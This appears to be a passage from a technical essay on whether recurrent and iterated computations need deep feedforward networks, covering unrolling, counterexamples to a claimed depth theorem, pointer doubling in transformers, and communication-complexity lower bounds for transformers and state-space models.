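Each of these steps becomes one block of a feedforward network. The block computes G, carries the old state past it, and averages the two. If G takes depth 3, the whole network has about 200 layers. The claimed minimum for the same ε is e^100, or about 10^43 layers, ignoring constants, so this network is a counterexample. The bound would still fail if G were very deep, because the iterative network has to run the same G at every step.

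After granting that unrolling takes a depth of order 1/√ε, the proof derives a lower bound on the assumption that each layer shrinks the error by a factor of about γ. To reach ε, the depth must then be at least

log(1/ε) / log(1/γ)

which is about 13 for γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001. Fein-Ashley concedes that this bound "appears only logarithmic" and replaces it with the exponential one by citing the two depth-separation theorems, but no calculation connects either theorem to contracting rules.

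Even the logarithmic bound fails for some rules, because a network's layers don't have to correspond to steps of the iteration. One example is G(s, y) = ReLU(y − s/2), with y between 0 and 1. For y = 0.9 and a starting state of 0, the next states are 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.61875, approaching the fixed point 0.6. The distance to the fixed point halves at each step, so the divergence (here half the squared distance) is below 0.0001 after six steps. Unrolling these steps gives six hidden layers of two units each, one for the state and one for y. But the fixed point is 2y/3 for every y in this range, so a network with no hidden layer can compute it exactly.

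Every case is this easy under Theorem 7.1's definition of the target. The definition requires one fixed point s* that is the same for all y, so the function that takes any starting state to the fixed point is constant, and an output layer with zero weights and bias s* computes it. The claim is interesting only if the fixed point may depend on y, as the solution of an equation depends on its coefficients. Unrolling covers that case too, since the network can pass y through its layers.

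The averaging is also unnecessary. Each direct application of G multiplies the divergence from the fixed point by at most γ, so for γ = 1/2 and a starting divergence of 1, 14 steps are enough. Averaging can be much slower. If G multiplies the state by 0.9, then 100 direct applications leave 0.003% of the initial distance to the fixed point, while 100 averaged steps leave about 43%. This G satisfies the only condition that Theorem 7.1 places on the rule, contraction, so it is also a counterexample to the claimed rate of C/(t + 1)².

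### How a bound on width became a bound on depth

The exponential bounds in the cited theorems are on width, not depth. Zhao advises reading depth separations as lower bounds against networks of restricted depth and controlled size. The unrolled network is too deep to belong to that class.

Specialists can also swap "depth" and "width". In the introduction to *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) explain that for certain functions, a slight cut in depth requires a huge increase in width. They later write that making the depth small "may require an exponential increase in the network depth". They evidently mean width, since depth is the quantity being reduced.

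Theorem 7.1 also extends a result about particular functions to every rule of a certain kind. Telgarsky's bound relies on the triangle map doubling small differences. A contracting rule instead brings states closer together, so its output after many steps hardly depends on the starting state.

The fixed point of a contracting rule can still be a complicated function of the data y, and Telgarsky's bound applies to the following example. Let the state be a list s₁, ..., s_k, and let f be the triangle map. Each step replaces s₁ by f(y) and every later entry s_i by f(s_(i−1)). After k steps the list is f(y), f²(y), ..., f^k(y), whatever it contained at the start, and further steps leave it unchanged.

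This rule contracts if the distance between two lists gives each entry a quarter of the weight of the one before it. Each step at most doubles the difference in an entry and moves it to the next entry, which has a quarter of the weight, so the total distance at least halves. The last entry of the fixed point is f^k(y), so Telgarsky's lower bound on the width of shallow networks applies to computing it, but k hidden layers of two units compute it exactly.

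A different kind of exponential growth can arise when the number of steps is exponential in the input length, as when a counter runs through all 2^n values of n bits. Unrolling still uses only one block per step, but the number of layers is then exponential in n.

### Narrow networks in place of wide ones

The unrolled network has to be as wide as the recurrent one, so a limit on width might seem to bring the exponential depth back. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for approximation, it does not. Their theorem starts from any ReLU network with d inputs, width n and depth L. For inputs in a bounded region, some network of width 5d (or 10, if that is larger) comes within any chosen ε of it, except on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small probability. Its depth is at most of order

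n²L² log(ABn/ε)

where A bounds the inputs and B the weights. The distribution of inputs must have a bounded density.

The narrow network processes the wide network's weights one at a time. Suppose a layer of the wide network receives the values 0.75 and 0.5, and the narrow network keeps four binary digits of each, 1100 and 1000. It packs them into the single binary number 0.11001000. To use the second value, it extracts digits five to eight using the triangle map, multiplies the result by the corresponding weight, and adds the product to a running total. When a unit's total is complete, the narrow network packs it into a new number for the next layer.

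The depth therefore grows with the number of weights, about n²L, times the number of digits per value. Each layer can multiply an error by about nB, so the number of digits must be proportional to L, which gives the depth its second factor of L. Like other ways of extracting digits with ReLUs, the method can fail for inputs very close to a rounding boundary.

For 100 steps of the 1,000-unit recurrent network in the table, with ten inputs, this gives a network of width 50 with on the order of 10^10 layers, times a logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, the number of layers grows only as T².

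Vardi and colleagues do give a construction whose depth is exponential in the number of steps. It copies a network exactly at every input, with width of order d + L and depth of order n^(L−1). For the unrolled network above, which has depth 101, that is about 10^300 layers. This is an upper bound from one construction and does not prove that narrow exact networks need so many layers. It is also relevant only when the copy must be much narrower than the unrolled network, which is already exact with 101 layers.

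### Running longer instead of building deeper

The advantage of a recurrent network is that one set of weights can serve every level of accuracy. Classical approximation theorems use a new network for each permitted error. In *A Quantifier-Reversal Approximation Paradigm for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hutter, Abadie and Bölcskei (2025) instead construct a single recurrent ReLU network for each polynomial in one variable, and the network's error falls exponentially with its running time.

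The basic case is squaring. For x between 0 and 1, the triangle map f satisfies

x − x² = f(x)/4 + f²(x)/16 + f³(x)/64 + ...

At each step, the recurrent network applies a rescaled triangle map and subtracts the next term from a running total that starts at x. For x = 0.3, the iterates of the triangle map f are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and the total falls from 0.3 to 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375 and 0.090625, approaching 0.3² = 0.09. The network has seven hidden units, and after t steps its error is at most 4^(−t)/4 for every x between −1 and 1.

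Six steps bring this error below 0.0001. Hutter and colleagues also unfold T steps into a feedforward network with T + 2 layers, where layers 2 to T + 1 share weights. The feedforward version of the squaring network therefore needs eight layers for this accuracy. Making the error a hundred times smaller takes four more steps in the recurrent network and four more layers in the feedforward network.

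The iteration converges more slowly for polynomials of higher degree. For degree 8, the theorem guarantees that the error bound falls by a factor of 4 every 12 steps. The number of steps still grows only like log(1/ε), and so does the number of layers in the unfolded network. A feedforward network designed directly for a given ε has depth of the same order.

### Where a feedforward copy falls short

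Neuroscientists have debated the equivalence of recurrent and feedforward networks under the name "unfolding argument". Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use it against theories that tie consciousness to the causal structure of a system. Its mathematical premise is that for any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out one of these theories, accepts this premise for recurrent systems that run in discrete steps.

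Doerig and colleagues base the premise on universal approximation, since both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function. Unrolling is a stronger basis because it gives an exact copy of known size, though only for a fixed number of steps. The universal approximation theorem does not give the number of units needed, and it concerns a fixed list of inputs.

A speaker at a seminar hosted by the Asia Pacific Consciousness Network objected that the equivalence may hold only for static functions. A recurrent system that receives a stream of inputs can respond differently to the same input at different times. To match it, a feedforward network must also receive the earlier inputs. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* gives an example that covers at least four time steps. The state of each relevant element passes along a chain of nodes, one per step, so later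 elements can combine past and present states.

A chain of fixed length stores only a fixed number of steps, so no single feedforward network can handle **inputs of unlimited length**. For example, a recurrent network can track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones with the update

p → ReLU(p + b) − 2 ReLU(p + b − 1)

where p is the parity so far and b is the next bit. These two units handle strings of any length. A feedforward network with 1,000 inputs has no place for the 1,001st bit. One needs a separate network for each length, even if a single short recipe describes them all.

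**Unknown stopping times** cause a similar problem. For example, one rule halves an even number, triples an odd number and adds 1, and stops on reaching 1. Starting from 26 it takes 10 steps, and starting from 27 it takes 111. An unrolled network for both numbers has 111 blocks, and the last 101 must leave the finished result for 26 unchanged. If nobody knows a limit on the number of steps, no number of blocks is certain to be enough.

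Stopping early can also save computation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier by Spoerer and co-authors that stops once its confidence passes a threshold, so it takes little time on easy images. With different thresholds, a single recurrent network roughly matched the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using the same average number of operations.

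A recurrent network whose weights change during use can still be unrolled if the run has a fixed length and the update rule is known. Copying the original weights into every block gives the wrong result once the weights change. Instead, one can treat the weights as part of the state and unroll the larger rule, which maps the current activity, weights and input to the next activity and weights. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* argues that such plasticity removes the equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks, and that a static feedforward network cannot capture these systems, but this is too strong for fixed-length runs with a known update rule.

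The larger rule costs more. For the 1,000-unit network, the state grows from a thousand numbers to about a million. Each block must also multiply pairs of numbers that both vary, which a ReLU network with fixed weights can only approximate. Hutter and colleagues do this with two squaring networks and the identity

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

where each extra layer reduces the error bound by a factor of 4. If the values stay bounded and each step magnifies earlier errors by at most a constant factor, a number of extra layers per step proportional to T keeps the final error small. The total depth then grows at most like T².

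The equivalence also covers only the outputs the networks produce without intervention. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unrolled systems tend to diverge from their recurrent counterparts after an intervention. Changing one weight affects every step of a recurrent network but only one step of the unrolled network.

Unrolling a recurrent network for T steps multiplies its number of units by T, which can make the unrolled version impossible to build. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call a network realistic if it fits the available hardware, and note that a realistic recurrent network can become unrealistic when unrolled. Doerig and colleagues concede that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones, which is a problem for brains because the skull limits their size.

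*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a network the size of the human brain over hundreds of milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources". The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. With one unit per neuron and one step per millisecond, unrolling 300 milliseconds takes about 26 trillion units. If each neuron needed a thousand units, it would take 26 quadrillion. The count would be supra-astronomical if the feedforward network could have only a few layers and its width had to grow like 2^T, where T is the number of steps. For 300 steps, that is about 10^90 units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

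## Iterated computations that need far fewer layers than steps

T steps of an iteration can always be unrolled into T blocks of layers, but many iterations need far fewer. The triangle map on binary digits is an extreme case, since a circuit can apply it any number of times in two levels of gates. That shortcut relies on a special formula for the digits. A more general method combines steps in pairs, then combines the pairs in pairs, and repeats this until one result remains, which takes about log₂ T rounds for T steps.

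### Combining transition tables

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at each step. Each symbol has a transition table, which lists the next state for each of the machine's S possible states. For example, a machine that counts up to 3 might have states 1, 2 and 3. The symbol a moves it from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and keeps it in 3 once it is there, while r resets it to 1. Reading a twice takes every state to 3, and reading r and then a takes every state to 2. The table for either pair of symbols has three entries, as does the table for a single symbol.

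A machine that works step by step cannot process symbol 501 until it has computed its state after symbol 500. The table for a symbol lists the next state for every possible current state, so a network can combine the tables for symbols 501 and 502 at the same time as all the other pairs. The grouping does not affect the result, as long as the order stays the same. With eight symbols, the first round leaves four tables, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one, whose entry for the starting state is the final state.

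A ReLU network can carry out each round in one hidden layer. It stores a table as an S × S grid of bits, where the bit in row q and column r is 1 if the table takes state q to state r. If table A comes before table B, the combined bit for q and r is

the sum over all states m of ReLU(A(q, m) + B(m, r) − 1)

because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when the bits a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The whole grid takes S³ units. When T is a power of two, the network has log₂ T hidden layers of at most S³T/2 units. For the three-state machine and 1,024 symbols, that is 10 hidden layers with at most 13,824 units each.

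Merging steps without tables requires a much wider network. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a network could also use √T layers that each handle √T symbols. If it ignores the machine's structure, it needs a width exponential in √T, because it must treat every possible string of √T symbols separately. For 1,024 bits, each layer would have to distinguish 2³² strings, more than four billion.

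### The parity of 1,024 bits

The parity machine has two states, even and odd. A 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 swaps it. Every combined table also does one or the other, so one bit describes it, and combining two tables means taking the XOR of their bits. The two ReLUs that update the running parity in a recurrent network also compute this XOR.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first round gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the second gives 1, 1, and the third gives 0. The 0 means the parity is even, which is correct because the input has four ones. For 1,024 bits, the method takes 10 rounds, while a machine that reads one bit at a time takes 1,024 steps.

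Parity has an even shorter solution because the order of the bits does not matter. Let s be the number of ones, which is just the sum of the inputs. One hidden layer computes the zigzag

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − ... − 2 ReLU(s − 1,023)

which is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. For s = 3, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

The next table compares the three networks. In the network that reads one bit per layer, the early layers also carry the bits that later layers need.

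| Method | Hidden layers | Widest layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per layer | 1,023 | 1,024 | 524,799 |
| Pairs | 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| Counting | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

All three networks have the same width, so the shorter ones do not pay for their lower depth with extra units.

### Following pointers by doubling

A second kind of iteration looks things up repeatedly. Each of N places holds a pointer to another place, and the task is to start somewhere and follow k pointers. Suppose the pointers are

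1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 4, 4 → 2, 5 → 1

In one round, every place replaces its pointer with the pointer it finds at its destination. Place 1 points to 3, and 3 points to 4, so place 1 now points to 4. After this round, the pointers are

1 → 4, 2 → 1, 3 → 2, 4 → 5, 5 → 3

and each one jumps two steps. Another round gives 1 → 5, which agrees with following the original pointers four times, through 3, 4 and 2 to 5. After ten rounds, each pointer jumps 1,024 steps.

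For other values of k, the network combines jumps whose lengths add up to k, such as jumps of 8, 4 and 1 for 13 steps. A ReLU network can use the same grids as before, because a list of N pointers is a transition table with N states. Each doubling then takes N³ units.

Doubling is necessary only if the pointers are part of the input. If they are fixed, the designer can compute the destination after k steps from each starting place and store these destinations in the weights. The network then needs only one lookup, however large k is.

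### Repeated linear maps

If each step multiplies the state s by the same matrix A, then T steps multiply it by A^T. Repeated squaring produces A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on, so A^1024 takes ten squarings. The steps can also vary and add an input. Let step t send s to A_t s + u_t. The first two steps together send s to

A₂A₁s + A₂u₁ + u₂

which has the same form, with the matrix A₂A₁ and the added vector A₂u₁ + u₂. With single numbers, doubling and adding 1, then tripling and adding 5, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 8. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) and *Yggdrasil* (2026) both use this rule to compute all T states of a linear recurrent network in depth of order log T.

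When the matrices are fixed, a feedforward network needs no hidden layers, since the final state is a weighted sum of the starting state and the inputs. Depth matters only when the matrices depend on the input, because the network then has to multiply varying numbers together. On binary digits, threshold circuits multiply two numbers in constant depth, so they handle T steps in depth of order log T. The circuit stays polynomial in size even though the products may have a number of digits proportional to T. On real numbers, a ReLU network needs extra layers to approximate each product.

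The shortcut also requires that the matrices not depend on the state. *Yggdrasil*'s theorem treats the mixture of matrices at each step as fixed. It can do this because a layer's mixture depends only on the symbols and the layer below. If the matrices depended on the state, the combined step would no longer be a single linear map.

Combining steps increases the total arithmetic. For a state of d numbers, one step takes about d² multiplications, while multiplying two matrices in the usual way takes d³. With d = 1,000, combining the steps in a tree takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic as running them one by one. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* avoids this by multiplying each entry of the state by its own factor, so combining two steps takes little more arithmetic than running them.

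### Logarithmic depth in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a list of numbers for each position in a text. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Attention is well suited to lookups because it can fetch the contents of a chosen position.

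Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run any machine with S states for T steps with depth of order log T and width of order S² per position. After l rounds, each position holds a table that maps every possible starting state to the state the machine reaches after reading the last 2^l symbols. In the next round, each position fetches the table held 2^l positions earlier and combines it with its own. All positions share the same weights, so the number of weights per layer does not grow with T.

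Some machines need even less depth. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can average the bits and the ReLU network can compute the parity from the average. Two layers are enough to track a position in a corridor with walls at both ends. Liu and colleagues also proved that constant depth suffices for every machine that splits into counters and resettable memory cells, although their bound on the width grows extremely fast with S. Machines that can produce every rearrangement of five objects do not split in this way, and researchers believe they need more layers as the input gets longer.

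In these constructions, the weights can differ from layer to layer and depend on T. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a looped transformer can do the same computation with one fixed set of weights for inputs of any length. For an input of n symbols, it repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then applies nine final layers. For 1,024 symbols, that is 89 layers. If the layers can have separate weights, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for the same input. The numbers inside the network need a precision that grows with log n.

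The same paper applies doubling to paths in a graph. Let B_l(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^l edges leads from i to j. Then B_(l+1)(i, j) is true exactly when B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) are both true for some vertex k. The transformer computes each round in two layers, but it needs n³ blank positions as working space for a graph with n vertices. A graph with 128 vertices takes 32 layers and about 2.1 million blank positions.

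This construction contradicts a theorem stated in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026), that finding paths of k edges takes a number of layers proportional to k, even when every position can attend to every other. The argument is that each layer extends a vertex's range by one edge. This holds for networks that pass messages only between neighbours. With full attention, a vertex can fetch the results that a distant vertex has already gathered, so its range can double in each layer.

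Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a lookup task. The task is to start at the last symbol of a string, find the most recent earlier copy of that symbol, move to the symbol that followed it, and repeat from there, for k lookups in total. In the string baebcabebdea, the last symbol is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so the answer is b for k = 1 and c for k = 2. They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and constant width can solve the task, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Their model allows any computation within a position, so the number of layers measures only rounds of communication between positions.

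For this task, reading the text step by step is worse than working in parallel. A recurrent network that reads a text of N symbols from left to right needs at least k layers or a memory of order N/k⁶ bits. The lookups lead back to earlier symbols, and a small memory cannot retain most of them. The memory bound is large only when N is much larger than k⁶.

### Whether training finds the shortcuts

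Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to run 19 different machines on sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of that length. The more complex machines needed more layers, but far fewer than 100. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse after improving.

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on their lookup task for every k up to 16. Four layers were enough for k up to 4, five for k up to 8, and six for k up to 16, as in their theorem. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled those in the proof.

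Merrill and Sabharwal measured how far models with 6 to 24 layers could track even rearrangements of five objects. Taking the best run at each depth, they fitted the number of layers needed for 95% accuracy at length n as

4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length therefore requires about five more layers. With the depth fixed at six layers and the width varied from 128 to 1,024, the reachable length grew by only about seven symbols each time the width doubled. This is the familiar exponential growth in required width when a network is too shallow.

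High accuracy alone does not show that a model combines steps in pairs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested language models that they had trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements. They ran a model on an altered sequence, replaced its internal values for the first part of the sequence at one layer with those from the original, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of rearrangements combined grew exponentially with depth, as the pairing method predicts, whereas step-by-step simulation would add one per layer. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models first worked out whether the total rearrangement was even or odd, and used pairing for the rest.

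The difficulty of training also depends on the examples. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain that alternates k rearrangements given in the input with k hidden ones that the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute the result. The paper proves that if the data contain only full chains, a broad class of learning methods that models gradient descent needs exponentially many examples or steps in k. If the data also contain chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent learns the task with polynomially many examples, because the short chains let it learn one round of doubling at a time.

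### Longer inputs than in training

A transformer of fixed depth can apply the pairing method only up to a fixed length, because L rounds combine at most 2^L symbols. Li and colleagues' models were perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones.

Counting has no such limit in principle, but trained models often fail at it too. Liu and colleagues' transformers lost accuracy on parity when the sequences were longer than in training or had a different share of ones. Accuracy depended on the number of ones, which suggests that the models had learned the parity of the counts they had seen but no rule for other counts. A recurrent network made no mistakes in the same tests.

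Transformers can also generalize to longer strings differently for similar machines. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings built from the pieces ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize differently in these two cases, and theorems about which machines a transformer can represent do not explain why.

Building the tree into the network works better. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) merge neighbouring pairs with one learned operation, using the same weights in every round, so a sequence of 500 symbols takes nine rounds. They trained the network on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. The network was perfect on 18 of 21 tasks and at least 96% accurate on the other three. On parity, at least two of the three transformer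 variants tested were at chance (about 50%), although one transformer layer can in theory compute parity. On the harder task of nested arithmetic with lists, every model was less accurate on longer inputs.

Looped transformers can run more loops on longer inputs, but training does not usually teach them to double the number of steps they cover with each loop. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026), two kinds of looped transformer learned to follow chains of relations when trained only on final answers. Their computation advanced by about one or two relations per loop. It continued to work somewhat beyond the training length, then broke down because early errors persisted and accumulated. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that models trained on 32-bit inputs failed at every greater length when they had only about log n loops for n bits.

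The strongest results on long sequences of moves use one loop per move. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model to swap five objects, requiring loop k to output the state after k moves and keeping the size of the internal values constant from loop to loop. After training on at most 32 moves, the model got all five positions right in 95.5% of sequences of 512 moves. In a related test, transformers of fixed depth with up to 7 billion weights were near chance at 16 times the training length. The looped model generalises further by using a number of layers proportional to the number of moves, rather than far fewer.

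### When the combined step becomes too large

The pairing method works only if the description of many combined steps stays small. A table for S states has S entries, so a machine with b bits of memory can require a table with 2^b entries. The next table shows how this affects the grid method.

| Memory bits | States | Units to combine two tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion |
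| 20 | about 1 million | about 10^18 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 10^36 |

A better lookup needs fewer units than this, but it still has to store a table with 2^b entries. A recurrent network with a state of 1,000 numbers has about 10^301 possible states even at one bit per number. Unrolling 100 steps of such a network takes 100,000 units, so for a rule without special structure, unrolling needs far fewer units than combining tables.

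Linear maps avoid this growth because their combined steps have a short description. A linear rule on 1,000 bits, with arithmetic modulo 2, also has 2^1,000 states, but a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of bits describes any number of its steps. The triangle map on binary digits also avoids it, since k steps amount to one shift of the digits and possibly a flip of them.

Most programs that change a large memory have no known short description of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal note, for example, that a transformer of logarithmic depth cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a fast parallel algorithm.

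## Lower bounds on depth for iterated tasks, proved and conjectured

The lack of a known shortcut does not prove that an iterated computation needs many layers. Researchers have proofs for a few tasks and a few kinds of network, and these proofs all show that a network of limited depth must be wide. For polynomial-time computations in general, there are only conjectures, some with strong evidence.

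### Fixed points of a repeated layer

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer again and again and reads its output from the state at which the layer no longer changes anything. With m units, this state z solves

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

where x is the input, and the output is a weighted sum of the entries of z. The model is equivalent to an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer, although a root-finding algorithm can often reach z faster than repetition does.

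At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Separation and Bias of Deep Equilibrium Models on Expressivity and Learning Dynamics*, proved that feedforward networks of moderate depth cannot match some of these models. For every m and every α between 0 and 1, there is a model of width m from which every ReLU network of depth at most m^α and width at most

2^(m^(1−α) − 1)

has an average gap of at least 1/16. With m = 100 and α = 1/2, this rules out networks of depth 10 and width 512. With m = 10,000, it rules out depth 100 and a width of about 6 × 10^29.

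The hard model computes the m-fold triangle map, plus a linear term. For m = 3 its units are

z₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), z₂ = ReLU(4x − 4z₁ − 1), z₃ = ReLU(8x − 8z₁ − 4z₂ − 1)

and its output is 8z₁ + 4z₂ + 2z₃. At x = 0.3 the units are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the output is 2. This equals 8x − f³(x) = 2.4 − 0.4, where f is the triangle map. With m units, the output is 2^m x − f^m(x), which has 2^m linear pieces. No equilibrium model of width m has more, because each unit is either on or off and each pattern of on and off units gives one linear formula. A feedforward network of depth L and width k has at most (2k)^(L−1) pieces along a line, and a comparison of crossings like Telgarsky's turns the shortage of pieces into an average gap. The linear term makes the output as large as 2^m, next to which a gap of 1/16 looks negligible, but one more unit that holds x can remove the term.

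Each unit in this model depends only on x and on the units before it, so the layer's output stops changing after m repetitions. A feedforward network with m hidden layers of three units computes the same function, using two units per layer for the triangle map and one to carry x. Accordingly, the theorem's lower bound on width falls as depth grows. At depth L = m^α the bound is 2^(m/L − 1), which for m = 100 is 512 units at depth 10, 2 at depth 50 and 1 at depth 100.

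Wu and colleagues also study a rule that takes exponentially many steps to settle. Let δ = 2^(−d), where d is the number of inputs, and let x be the first input, which is the only one that matters. The rule is

z → (x − δ)z + δx/2

At x = 1 the fixed point is 1/2, and each step closes only a fraction δ of the remaining distance. For d = 20, starting from 0, getting within 0.05 of the fixed point takes about 2.4 million steps. An equilibrium model of width 5/ε matches the fixed point to within ε at every x. A feedforward network of constant depth and less than exponential width needs some weights exponential in d to do this, because the fixed point rises from about 1/4 to 1/2 over the last 2^(−d) of the interval.

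This second bound concerns the size of the weights, and it no longer applies once the depth is about d. Twenty layers that each double 1 − x produce v = 2^20(1 − x). The fixed point is within a millionth of 1/(2(1 + v)), which one more layer of about ten units approximates to within 0.05. A network with 21 hidden layers and small weights can therefore replace 2.4 million steps of the iteration.

*Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that any locally Lipschitz function can be the fixed point of a well-behaved contracting rule, even if the function's slope grows without limit near the edge of its domain. For example, the rule y → y − (xy − 1)/2 converges to 1/x for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.01 the error shrinks by only 0.5% per step, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes about 920 steps. The result describes what iteration can express and gives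 no lower bound on the depth of a feedforward network.

### Composing functions in a transformer

The proofs for transformers use communication complexity, which counts the bits that people holding different parts of an input must exchange to compute something together. Suppose Faye has a table of a function f on n objects, Grace has a table of g, and Xavier has an object x and wants f(g(x)). Xavier can send x to Grace, Grace can send g(x) to Faye, and Faye can send the answer to Xavier. For n = 1,000, each message takes ten bits.

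Now suppose Faye has to write to Xavier before she knows g(x). Her message must let Xavier reconstruct her whole table. If two different tables led to the same message, he could not tell which one she had, and g(x) might be an entry where they differ. The message therefore takes n log₂ n bits, or about 10,000. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) applies this argument to a single-layer transformer, where the final position must collect information from the table of f before it has computed g(x). With H attention heads of d numbers each, at p bits per number, the layer fails whenever H(d + 1)p is below n log n.

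Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to several layers. They consider decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models, in which each position collects information only from earlier positions. The input lists L functions in reverse order of use, then a starting value, and finally a list of numbers w₁, w₂, and so on. Each later function takes two arguments, the result so far and one of these numbers:

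i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = f₃(w₂, i₂), ...

The extra numbers prevent pointer doubling. Without them, the positions that hold f₂ could look up f₃ in advance and store two-step jumps. The numbers come last, so no position that holds a table can access them.

Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot solve this task for inputs of length n if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where L may grow as fast as about log log n. With L + 1 layers, a transformer whose size is only a power of log n is enough, because the final position can do one lookup per layer.

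In the proof, each function belongs to a different person, and each layer is one round of messages whose length depends on H × d × p. After every round, one can choose a large set of possible tables for the remaining functions that would all have led to the same messages. After L rounds, the person who must answer still cannot distinguish between the tables in a large set for the last function, and so gives the same answer for all of them. The set is so large that some of its tables differ on an entry that the question might concern, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

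For L = 2, the theorem's threshold for H × d × p is n^(1/256), which is about 1.06 for an input of a million tokens. Ruling out a two-layer transformer with H × d × p = 1,000 would take an input of 10^768 tokens. The theorem shows that a transformer of fixed depth and size eventually fails as the input grows, but it does not rule out any transformer of practical size.

The lower bound also depends on information flowing in only one direction. If every position can collect information from every other, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. Chen and colleagues show that comparable lower bounds for such transformers would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits. A decoder-only transformer with a single layer can also solve the task if it writes each intermediate result into the text and reads it back, which makes the computation recurrent, with L steps.

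### Composing functions in state-space models

State-space models are language models built from restricted recurrent layers. Each layer reads the text from left to right, and at each symbol it multiplies its state by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and vector can depend on the current symbol but not on the state. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model reads one of N possible starting objects, then complete tables of K functions in the order they are applied, and outputs the final object.

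An ordinary recurrent network can compose the functions in one pass. It stores the current object in its state, reads the next table until it reaches that object's entry, and then stores the result. A state-space layer cannot select the entry this way, because how it processes a symbol does not depend on its state. Zubić and colleagues proved that a model with L layers can compose L + 3 functions only if d²p is at least of order N/L³, where d is the number of entries in a layer's state and p is the number of bits per entry. A model with K + 1 layers can compose K functions with only one number of about log₂ N bits in each layer's state.

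For N = 1 billion and 13 functions, a ten-layer network needs d²p on the order of a million, ignoring constants, where d is how many numbers each layer's state holds and p is the bits per number. At 16 bits per number, d is about 250. A fourteen-layer network needs only one number of about 30 bits.

Steps of this form combine, so the proof can describe a whole table's effect on a layer's state with one matrix and one vector, or d² + d numbers. If each table is given to a different player in a communication game, the players can simulate a layer with one round of short messages, so known lower bounds on following pointers with too few rounds apply. A single layer is enough for any number of functions if the model may insert one token of its own after each input symbol, because its output can then influence how it reads the next symbol.

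| Result | Network | Depth | Too small at that depth | Enough with more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Feedforward ReLU | m^α | Width up to 2^(m^(1−α) − 1) | Depth m + 1, width 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Decoder-only transformer | L | H × d × p up to n^(2^(−4L)) | L + 1 layers, size a power of log n |
| Zubić and colleagues | State-space model | L | d²p below order N/L³ | L + 4 layers, d = 1 |

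Each of the three tasks needs at most about one layer per step. The two bounds on composing functions also depend on the order in which the network reads its input, because an unrestricted feedforward network can combine the tables in pairs.

### Polynomial time and few layers

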